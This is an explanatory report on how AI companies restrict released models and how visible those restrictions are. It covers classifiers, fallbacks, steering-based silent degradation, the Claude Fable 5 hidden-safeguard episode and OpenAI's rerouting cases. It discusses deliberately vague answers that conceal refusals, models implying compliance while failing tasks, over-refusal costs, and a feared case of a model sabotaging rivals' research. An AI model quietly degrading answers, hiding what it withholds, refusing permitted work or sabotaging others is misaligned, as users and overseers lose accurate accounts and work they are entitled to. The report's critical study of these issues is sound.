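# Transparency and Independent Audit of the Safety Restrictions That AI Users Encounter

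## What limits do AI companies place on released models, and what can users see of them?

AI companies rarely let the public use everything a new model can do. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that checks its inputs and outputs, and reserve some abilities for vetted customers. A restriction is any limit on what a released model will do, or for whom. A safeguard is a technical measure that enforces a restriction for a stated safety reason. The most prominent safeguards deal with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. Others keep sexual content from minors or stop people from copying a model by collecting its answers, which is called distillation.

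These limits can change what a customer gets. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards at release, both have the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Vetted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted, an arrangement companies call trusted access. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which does about as well on cybersecurity tests as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because its safeguards send cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

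AI companies restricted who could use a model before they restricted what it would answer for a given person. In a staged release, a company opens a model or a capability to successively wider groups. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the intervals as time to watch malicious users and study possible harms. OpenAI set an early example with GPT-2, a text generator. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) recounts that the company published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and held the largest back for nine months, out of concern about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. Anyone could see which versions OpenAI had not yet published. Many restrictions on current chatbots apply request by request, and these are much harder to see.

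### The path of one request

When a microbiology teacher asks a chatbot how a certain toxin damages cells and attaches her lecture notes, her request may go through half a dozen checks before she reads a reply. The order below is typical, but companies arrange the checks differently and some leave one out.

The system may treat the teacher differently before it processes anything she has written. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, states that accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tighter limits for users the company knows or predicts to be under 18, and a prediction can be wrong. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's safeguards use what it calls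 account trust signals. At this point the teacher notices nothing. She may later find out that a colleague gets an answer to a question the system will not take from her, and even then she could attribute the difference to wording.

Next, the company or the developer of the app places a system prompt ahead of the teacher's message. This is a set of standing instructions to the model, which users usually do not see. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* gives developers a sample that lists subjects for the model to avoid or treat with care. It also includes a stock reply for prohibited subjects, which begins "I am unable to help with this request". If the teacher's question is on a prohibited subject, she sees the stock reply but not the list.

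A classifier may then check the request. This is a separate automated system that flags requests or answers in a prohibited category. The classifiers on Fable 5 run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. So the lecture notes could trigger one even if the question alone would not. The company chooses how easily a classifier is triggered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early account of the method, describes a search through many settings for the ones that caught the most jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) while keeping mistakes below fixed ceilings. One ceiling was an increase of half a percent on a set of longer conversations. Anthropic was much stricter with Fable 5, launching it with almost all biology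 queries blocked and knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse, which means openly declining all or part of the request. Companies train models to refuse just as they train their other behavior. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The teacher would see a few polite sentences in the model's ordinary prose. She might also get a partial answer. OpenAI grades its models on whether a response stays within its safety policies, so a cautious partial answer can pass as well as a refusal. The company measures needless refusals and excessive caveats separately.

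A second classifier may check the answer as the model writes it. If it flags the answer partway through, the text stops, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard the partial answer. This two-classifier design is giving way to systems that judge the question and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the two approaches, and its production version starts with a test of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, before any more demanding checks. These designs look alike to the teacher.

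The last possibility is a fallback, in which the system hands the flagged request to a less capable model, with or without telling the user. Anthropic's own apps are supposed to show a notice (a message that the company applied a restriction to this particular request) and a label naming the model that answered. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can turn off this switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning outright, without handing them to a second model.

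If the teacher reaches the model through another company's app, Anthropic sends the refusal information to the developer's program instead. It contains a code for "refusal", usually a category such as "bio" or "cyber", and a one-line explanation, though Anthropic leaves the last two blank when the refusal matches no named category. The developer decides whether to show any of it to the teacher. Anthropic's *串流拒絕*, an earlier Chinese-language guide, warned developers that the code came with no refusal message and that they would have to write their own. Even a conscientious developer can miss when a weaker model is answering. For about an hour after a fallback, the system may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model, without the marker that announced the first handover. To detect this, the program has to check the model's name and the usage record.

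Software agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can also be interrupted while they work. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that looks for unauthorized actions. When the monitor pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be asked to review the action, but a task sent through a developer's program just stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor can interrupt work with no evident connection to cybersecurity. Companies also review conversations afterward, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and, in severe cases, closed accounts among the results.

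### Weakening an answer without refusing

Every outcome described so far leaves some trace on the screen, at least in principle, but another kind does not. The launch version of Fable 5's system card listed three ways to make a model less effective on chosen subjects while it continues to answer: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Willison (2026) quoted that version in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* before Anthropic revised it.

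Prompt modification, the simplest method, adds words to the request before the model receives it. Anthropic had described a benign-sounding version the year before, in which the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply if a classifier suspects that someone wants spam or malware. An instruction to stay general and leave out working code would weaken an answer in the same way. The model itself does not change, and the next customer's request goes through without the extra words.

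Steering vectors work below the level of words. A language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers, its activations, through a stack of layers. Anthropic describes them as intermediate results, normally used and then discarded, and its newer classifiers read them for signs of harmful content. Steering alters them instead. Engineers look for a direction in this space of numbers that goes with some trait or subject, often by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Call the direction $v$. While the model is running, they replace the activations $h$ at some layer with

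$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets how hard to push and in which direction. If $v$ happened to track technical detail, a negative $\alpha$ might make the answer vaguer, with no instruction anywhere for the model to repeat or a user to find.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In one common version, engineers add the product of two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, to a large table of weights $W$, so that the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, they hold 160,000 between them, or 0.16% as many. A company could train these added weights on mediocre answers in one field, switch them on when a classifier flags a request, and switch them off for the next request.

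A company could disclose its use of any of these methods, for example by printing a notice above a steered answer or a fallback. Silent degradation means deliberately giving a weaker answer without telling the user, and it includes unannounced fallbacks. Users can't easily detect it because models also give poor answers when no safeguard is involved. A refusal would send the teacher to a colleague or a textbook, but she may put a subtly worse explanation straight into her lecture.

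### Five things a company can hide

A company can conceal that a restriction exists, what it covers, whether the company applied it to a particular request and why, and how often it makes mistakes. Disclosing one of these does not commit the company to disclosing the others. For example, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had a safeguard against work on rival frontier models, and said in the same passage that users would not see it operate. A user who got a disappointing answer therefore could not tell whether the safeguard was the cause. Anthropic reversed the decision to hide the safeguard's operation within days, and described it to Fortune (2026) as "the wrong tradeoff".

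Anthropic's help pages still include a milder and less deliberate case. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company says it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, but it doesn't say whether it notifies them when it does.

Published descriptions of restrictions vary in detail. Anthropic lists the subjects on which Fable 5 may fall back, including ones as specific as drug design and software for certain non-standard chips. A biologist can work out from this list roughly whether her work is affected, but she would learn much more from the rules behind the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* reproduces its rules on chemical weapons in an appendix. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's biology safeguards describes rewriting the rules with advice from experts but does not reproduce them.

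Safety systems often generate reasons for their decisions, whether or not anyone outside sees them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier with openly available weights, argues that running a service takes more than a verdict of safe or unsafe. Its classifier also returns the main policy category, a confidence score and any further categories, so a team can send doubtful cases to human reviewers and count mistakes by subject. Anthropic passes the category on to developers. But a category explains only part of a decision, since "This could enable biological harm" does not tell the teacher whether her question or page nine of her notes triggered the classifier.

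Error rates are the hardest of the five to determine, partly because several other figures resemble them. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that its safeguards added 0.38% to the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude conversations, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Anthropic said in August 2026 that an update had cut biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%, but did not state the starting rate. As of September, it also charges customers for requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, if they fall under biology, distillation or frontier model development. Its reason is that false positives (legitimate requests that a safeguard flags by mistake) are rarest in those categories, but it does not tell customers the rates.

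A published error rate means little unless the company also explains what it counts as an error. Anthropic's biology classifier deliberately blocks some content that is very likely harmless, as a safety margin. If a teacher's harmless request falls within that margin, Anthropic counts the block as a false positive, even though the classifier followed its rules. A company that counted only departures from its own rules would report a much lower error rate for the same classifier.

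### Transparency, accountability and independent audit

Transparency, accountability and independent audit are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency means that people outside a company can get information about what it does. Accountability means that the company has to explain its decisions to somebody with power over it, and faces consequences if the explanation is inadequate. In an independent audit, a body that the company does not control checks the company's claims against evidence.

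If the teacher's question has gone to the weaker model, the notice on her screen is a form of transparency. Accountability would begin if she could contest the block, or if a regulator could demand the reasons for it and impose a penalty. An auditor would check a sample of flagged requests from the company's records, which might include hers, to see whether mistakes were as rare as the company claimed. Any of these can exist without the other two. For example, an auditor can work under a confidentiality agreement and publish nothing, and a company can publish hundreds of pages about its safeguards in a country where no one has the authority to act on them.

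Outside testing is not automatically an audit, since the company may set the terms. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 itself and engaged external evaluators for others, on terms it set. It used the external evaluators' findings in its launch decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers might fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It recommends audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party choosing who gets access. The same worry applies to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access to a company's systems and staff comparable to an employee's. They can see far more than a tester who only sends in questions, but they also need some protection against the company ending their access because of what they find.

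## What happened when companies limited users without telling them?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed some users' answers without telling them at the time. OpenAI did so twice, by sending messages to a different model from the one the user had picked. Anthropic kept the user's chosen model but weakened its answers. The Anthropic case is the most fully documented because the company described the safeguard in writing on the day it released the model.

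### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Opus 4.8 would answer any request they flagged, and Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

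The 319-page system card released the same day added a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. It appeared on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's examples were the software that prepares and feeds data to a model in its first stage of training, the systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of specialized chips. In the original wording, which Willison copied, the safeguards for this area "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would keep answering instead of falling back to another model. Prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning would make its answers less effective. Anthropic introduced these techniques with "methods such as", so readers could not be sure the list was complete.

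Anthropic took its reasons from a risk report it had published in February. It worried about helping other developers build powerful systems as dangerous as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the terms would not stop the people most willing to break them, so Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a later clarification that the main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans achieve very little.

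These are all reasons to restrict the work, but none is a reason to hide the restriction from users. Anthropic gave its reasons for the secrecy only after the backlash.

The argument for the restriction is also slightly at odds with the rest of the card, where Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic considered the model too weak to count as a danger under its own category for automated research, yet strong enough that rivals should not have its full help. These positions are compatible, since a model can save a rival's engineers a good deal of time long before it can replace them. But Anthropic evidently set a much lower threshold for the safeguard than for the official risk category.

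### How many people would it have affected?

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If "traffic" means requests, 0.03% is about three in every 10,000.

The average is small, but it is of limited use to anyone who actually builds models. Suppose that nearly all the interventions fell on a small group of organizations, and that this group sent a share $s$ of all traffic. The rate within the group would then be

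$$r = \frac{0.0003}{s}$$

If the group made up 0.1% of organizations and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of its requests. If its members were heavy users and sent 1% of the traffic, the rate would have been 3%. Anthropic's figures are consistent with both cases. The published average could be accurate even if a laboratory in the group was getting weakened answers all day.

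The launch announcement made matters worse for such a laboratory. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Sessions with a hidden intervention also involved no fallback, so an engineer who had read the announcement but not page 13 of the card would have assumed she had the full model whenever she saw no notice.

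Some evidence also suggests that it is hard to weaken a model in this way without side effects. In the card's section on model welfare, which deals with whether the model might have experiences that matter morally, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with behavior it described as apparent distress. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched, compared with the model without the safeguard. That is reassuring about distress, but it doesn't show whether answers on neighboring subjects got worse. On that question, Anthropic wrote in the original card that it expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended one.

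### What the critics objected to

The reaction began within hours. Willison credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected differing complaints from researchers, developers and policy experts, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who had recently led work on open models at the institute AI2, objected mainly to the secrecy. He called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in "an under the table fashion". In a longer piece for Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters oversensitive, but thought Anthropic was within its power to use them and consistent in doing so. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned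 AI". He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own profession, which is building models.

Lambert also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position and calling that safety. If the company regarded AI research as dangerous in the way that biology can be, he argued, it could have built a classifier and openly sent those requests to a weaker model, but it had treated this one subject differently. This inference is weaker than his complaint about trust, because Anthropic soon offered a technical reason for the difference, and a company can worry about both its rivals' safety and its own lead. Mowshowitz thought that both motives were involved and that either was a legitimate reason to restrict the work. Still, Lambert was right to ask about the open design, and Anthropic later adopted it.

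Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was concerned about how the episode would affect the wider argument over AI safety. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes another of his posts, in which he called it "shockingly hostile and a terrible look" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. By Mowshowitz's account, Ball concluded after the reversal that Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing, and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary for now.

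Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, wrote that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Notifying users would not resolve this objection, because a rival who is told that Opus 4.8 answered her question still has a weaker tool than Anthropic's own staff.

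Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, imagined the company refusing to help with AI for cancer, and its model "becoming a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Neither is close to the examples in the card, and Anthropic expected the vast majority of coding work to be unaffected. But classifiers make mistakes, and if the safeguard wrongly flagged a medical researcher's request, the researcher would have received no notice to complain about.

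Understanding AI reports a related worry that the restrictions would stop academics from benchmarking the model, which means scoring it on standard tests. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could point to the 20.9% of Fable's trials in which Opus 4.8 took over after a safety refusal. An outside tester can also count visible fallbacks and decide what the score means. If the intervention were hidden, the tester would record a lower score and probably blame the model.

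Mowshowitz came closest to defending the original choice. He thought it was the most user-friendly option compatible with what Anthropic wanted, judged by the answers people would get, because a safeguard that users can't see can be aimed at very few of them. But he still called it a "very bad move" because many more people would worry about the safeguard than would be affected by it. Using made-up numbers, he argued that leaving people to wonder whether Anthropic had tampered with their answers to 3% of all queries would be far worse than openly downgrading 0.3%. He also saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be well above the estimated 0.03%. Without notices, users had no direct way to check the claims or the estimate.

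He also pointed out that every AI company inhibits some answers invisibly, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. This makes the hidden safeguard look less exceptional than some critics suggested. But that kind of training shapes the model everybody gets, while Anthropic's safeguard switched on for particular requests. Two customers could therefore pay for the same model, see the same name on the screen and get different abilities.

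### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on the evening of Wednesday, June 10, well under 48 hours after the launch, according to Understanding AI. The company told Wired that it would make the safeguards visible and apologized "for not getting the balance right", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

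ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, later gave a fuller explanation. It said the company had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely. Because people can probe a visible safeguard, Anthropic would have needed more time to make one robust. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it with very few false positives. Anthropic now accepted that users should be able to see which safeguards applied and why. From that week, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and users would see this every time. Anthropic warned that the visible safeguard would flag more legitimate work while the company improved its classifiers. It also told people how to report mistakes, including through an appeal form for requests sent through a developer's program.

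The existing visible filters had already made such mistakes. That Wednesday, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. Because the downgrade was visible, he could recognize the error immediately and write about it. By the time he published, the same question got a normal answer.

Critics differed in how much credit they gave Anthropic for the reversal. Mowshowitz graded its speed and completeness A+ but the explanation B-, because he wanted the company to take more responsibility for the error and how it had happened. Lambert praised the quick change in a note added to his Interconnects essay on June 11, but said it did not fully address the broken trust. Willison was glad that Anthropic had ended the secrecy but would have preferred it to drop the whole category of refusals. Howard's objection still applied, since Anthropic had changed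 what users could see but kept the restriction.

The new arrangement was in effect only briefly. Developers who had Anthropic's servers switch models for them were not due to get the change for a few more days, and on June 12 Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US government directive.

Anthropic also rewrote the system card on June 11. To its credit, it added a changelog and acknowledged there that an earlier version had described different safeguards. But the current file no longer contains the original passage or the two estimates, so readers who want the original wording have to rely on copies other people made. Only a short description of the old method remains, in the welfare section, where Anthropic refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

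Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models running with the earlier safeguard, meaning how far their behavior matched what the company intended. It explained in the changelog that the footnote was "no longer relevant", though it would be relevant to anyone investigating the episode. The footnote was part of a discussion of the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, and Mowshowitz remarked on the tension between that concern and the new restrictions. Anthropic considers it a hazard if its model sabotages a rival's research on its own initiative, yet for two days the company's policy was to deliberately make the model worse at some of that research. A company's deliberate decision is easier to predict and reverse than a model's misbehavior, but an engineer who received a bad answer could not have told which had caused it.

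### Conflicting accounts of the Fable 5 case

Press reports disagree about what Anthropic hid. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in Fable 5's system card from the first day and stated there that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model in these cases. Engadget wrongly reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not disclose the restriction.

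The original wording also shows that cybersecurity, biology and distillation requests were not meant to be handled silently. Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards would be invisible "unlike our interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts". This matches the promise in the launch announcement, and Goldman describes the cybersecurity and biology restrictions as redirecting users with a notification. So the card identifies one of the four new safeguards as hidden. These documents establish only how the safeguards were designed, and a notice could still have failed to appear in practice, particularly in another company's app.

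The original card gives 0.03% as the share of traffic affected by the hidden version. Neither the revised section on safeguards nor the ClaudeDevs statement gives a percentage for the visible version that replaced it. Some accounts give a later figure of 0.05%, but these documents do not support it as Anthropic's estimate. A somewhat higher rate would not be surprising, since Anthropic warned about false positives.

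### ChatGPT, September 2025

Nine months earlier, OpenAI had a similar dispute with a very different group of users. On September 2, 2025, in a post titled *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. A week before the post, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

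Late in the month, users noticed that the tone of ChatGPT's replies was changing partway through conversations. Many were paying customers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o in August, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for subscribers after protests. Users complained that although they had selected GPT-4o, a stricter model was answering emotional messages, including ones from people in no apparent crisis.

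Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the change on X on September 27. He said OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that might switch to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases, when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. The switch was temporary and applied message by message. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked.

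OpenAI had announced the system more than three weeks in advance, which is a fair reply to its critics. But "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. Someone who had read the September 2 post might reasonably have expected the system to leave an ordinary conversation about a breakup alone. The offer to name the model on request helped only users who already suspected a switch.

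It is harder to tell whether these users got a worse answer than in the Fable 5 case, where Anthropic intended to make its model less effective. OpenAI intended to give vulnerable people more careful replies, and the models it switched to were not less capable in general, so this was not a fallback in the usual sense. The new answer may well have been better for a person in danger. But if a user was in no danger and wanted GPT-4o for companionship, OpenAI had overridden a choice she was paying for and left her to discover the switch herself.

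OpenAI then made bigger changes to the system than to what it told users. In early October it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to handle distress better, and began sending the sensitive parts of conversations there. ChatGPT continued to tell users which model was active when they asked. On October 14 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that it had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health and would be able to relax the restrictions in most cases.

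### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's next case involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that it released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI ran automated monitors for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent traffic they flagged as high-risk to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity work. At first, users saw no notice of this in Codex.

OpenAI had disclosed the policy in its developer documentation, which described the rerouting and the reason for it, and predicted that it would affect a very small portion of traffic. The same page listed in-product notifications among the things OpenAI was still working on. Programmers who hadn't read it could learn of the switch from technical logs, which recorded the server's response as coming from GPT-5.2 although they had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. Some complained on the project's public page on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

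OpenAI later added a warning to the command-line version of Codex. It names GPT-5.2 as the fallback, gives potentially high-risk cyber activity as the reason, and links to an application for trusted access. This is a much better notice than a model name alone, because a security researcher who reads it knows what has happened and what to do next. The wording also shows that OpenAI had flagged the account, so a programmer who sees it while working on harmless code would have reason to look for the cause in her earlier work. Without the warning, she could have spent a long time rephrasing a request that hadn't caused the switch.

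### The three cases compared

The table sets out what each company disclosed during the period in dispute, before it made any changes.

| What a company can hide | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | ChatGPT, September 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the restriction exists | Disclosed on page 13 of the system card, but not in the launch announcement | Announced more than three weeks earlier | Disclosed in developer documentation |
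| What it covers | A general description with three examples | First "acute distress", then the broader "sensitive and emotional topics" | Suspicious cybersecurity activity, in general terms |
| Whether it applied to a particular request | Hidden by design | Active model named only if the user asked | No notice in the product at first, but technical logs named the model |
| Why it applied to that request | Hidden, with only a general reason in the card | General reason only | General reason only, until the later warning |
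| How often it made mistakes | No rate, only estimates of the traffic and organizations affected | No rate | No rate |

In all three cases, the company had told the public something about the restriction before the complaints began. People objected most to learning from a general document, or from each other, about something that might have happened to their own messages. The OpenAI users were looking for a second model, whose name can appear in a log or a reply. Fable 5 users would have had no such clue, because the model they had selected was the one that gave the weakened answer.

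Anthropic published the most precise number of the three, an estimate that its safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. The number is easy to misread because it doesn't measure how often the safeguard restricted the wrong users. The error rate among the affected requests could be anywhere from zero, if they all came from rivals building frontier models, to 100%, if they all came from students.

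## Does disclosing a restriction increase users' trust?

Disclosure does not reliably increase trust. People tend to rate a refusal with a reason above one without, but they rate an answer above both, and some disclosures lower trust. The backlashes over Fable 5 and ChatGPT's rerouting can't establish whether disclosure increases trust, because they came from vocal users rather than a representative sample. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies one such group, the Keep4o campaigners.

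Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or company. It is justified when it matches how reliable the system or company is, so more trust is not always better. A notice about a restriction can reduce users' trust while making it better justified.

### Trust and justified trust

Suppose the microbiology teacher gets 100 answers from a chatbot, and ten of them come from a weaker model. If she sees no notices and can't tell the answers apart, she might rely on 90 of them, 81 from the strong model and nine from the weak one. Notices might make her warier in general, so that she relies on only 80, of which 78 come from the strong model and two from the weak one. A survey would probably record this as a loss of trust. But she has become much better at choosing which answers to rely on. One simple measure of this is the difference

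$$D = P(\text{relies} \mid \text{strong answer}) - P(\text{relies} \mid \text{weak answer})$$

$D$ is 81/90 − 9/10 = 0 without notices and 78/90 − 2/10 ≈ 0.67 with them. These numbers are invented, and a weaker model's answer is often good, but the example shows why we can't judge from a trust rating alone whether disclosure worked.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. One group of 238 people saw the tactics while using the chatbot, and a control group of 250 learned of them only in a debriefing. Once both groups knew about the tactics, the group that had used the interface still rated the chatbot's advice as less accurate (3.15 against 3.93) and intended to rely on it less (2.81 against 3.63). Both differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Lower trust was the correct response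 because the chatbot had been manipulating participants.

After the debriefing, accuracy ratings also fell less among people who had seen the tactics earlier (by 0.61) than in the control group (by 0.98). The drop in intended reliance did not differ clearly between the groups, so these results only partly support the idea that early disclosure prevents a later collapse of trust.

Trust can also stay high when it should fall. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. If a company quietly weakens its answers and its satisfaction scores stay the same, the only reason may be that users didn't notice the change.

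### What a refusal costs

The best evidence on what people do after a refusal comes from chat logs. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treated this as a natural experiment on 15 models. He estimated

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1]$$

where $T = 1$ means that the model refused the first request, and $Y$ is 1 if the user then sent another message and 0 if not. $Y(1)$ is what the user does after a refusal and $Y(0)$ is what the same user would have done after an answer. So $\tau$ is the change in continued use that refusals caused in the conversations that had them.

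Kireyev had precise enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other six. Adjusting for what people had asked matters a great deal, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. On one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but this shrank to about three points, no longer clearly different from zero, once he compared similar requests.

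Continuing a conversation is a poor measure of trust, though. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make people send more messages, although the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev had a model classify those messages, and 78% of those containing text retried or escalated the refused request. The logs also come from research-oriented chat services, where many users are enthusiasts and testers.

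Kireyev summarizes an earlier study by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the requests, so part of that gap may have the same cause as Koala's.

### Vague answers score better than open refusals

The wording of a refusal makes a large difference. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Wester and colleagues, people often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than denials that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. Kireyev puts the sample at about 105 people.

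Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger test with 480 people in the United States. Each participant read eight requests, was told to imagine having a harmless or malicious purpose, and rated a response to each request that had been prepared in advance. That gave 3,840 ratings on each seven-point scale. The table shows how far each type of response scored above or below a full answer.

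| Response | Satisfaction | Apparent transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised apparent transparency by about a point and a half and satisfaction by about three-quarters of a point. The explained refusal still scored far lower on satisfaction than the vague partial answer.

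Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They told the model that wrote these answers not to mention any refusal or limitation. Participants rated them at least as transparent as refusals that openly gave a reason. The gap of 0.16 points is too small to mean much, but a response that conceals what it withholds should have scored much lower. The survey asked whether the chatbot seemed open about its decisions on what to disclose, and people evidently can't judge that from an answer whose omissions they can't see.

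They noticed that something was missing. They rated the partial answer 1.34 points below a full one on how fully it complied with the request, and a refusal without a reason 4.18 points below. So they could tell that the partial answer was somewhat unhelpful, but had no way to know that its author had made it unhelpful on purpose.

This is the closest published result to a test of silent degradation, but it is not very close. Participants were playing a role and did not have to use the answers. Some questions were as mild as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", where a vague reply does little harm. Nobody told participants afterwards which answers had withheld information and then asked them to rate the chatbot again. Nobody saw the same partial answer with a sentence stating what it left out, so the result does not show how much of that answer's popularity depended on concealment.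 The refusal with an alternative, which openly declined and then offered something related, scored much worse, but it also gave people less of what they had asked for.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers as a way to stay safe without annoying people. This is troubling advice on disclosure, because a company that followed it exactly would be training its model to hide restrictions. The nine models they tested seldom gave partial answers, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly give responses that imply some compliance and then fail to do what the user asked. A company that trains models on users' ratings could get such responses without intending to deceive anyone, because users rate them well.

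Ratings also can't tell a company whether a restriction is right. Participants preferred full answers even when they were imagining a malicious purpose.

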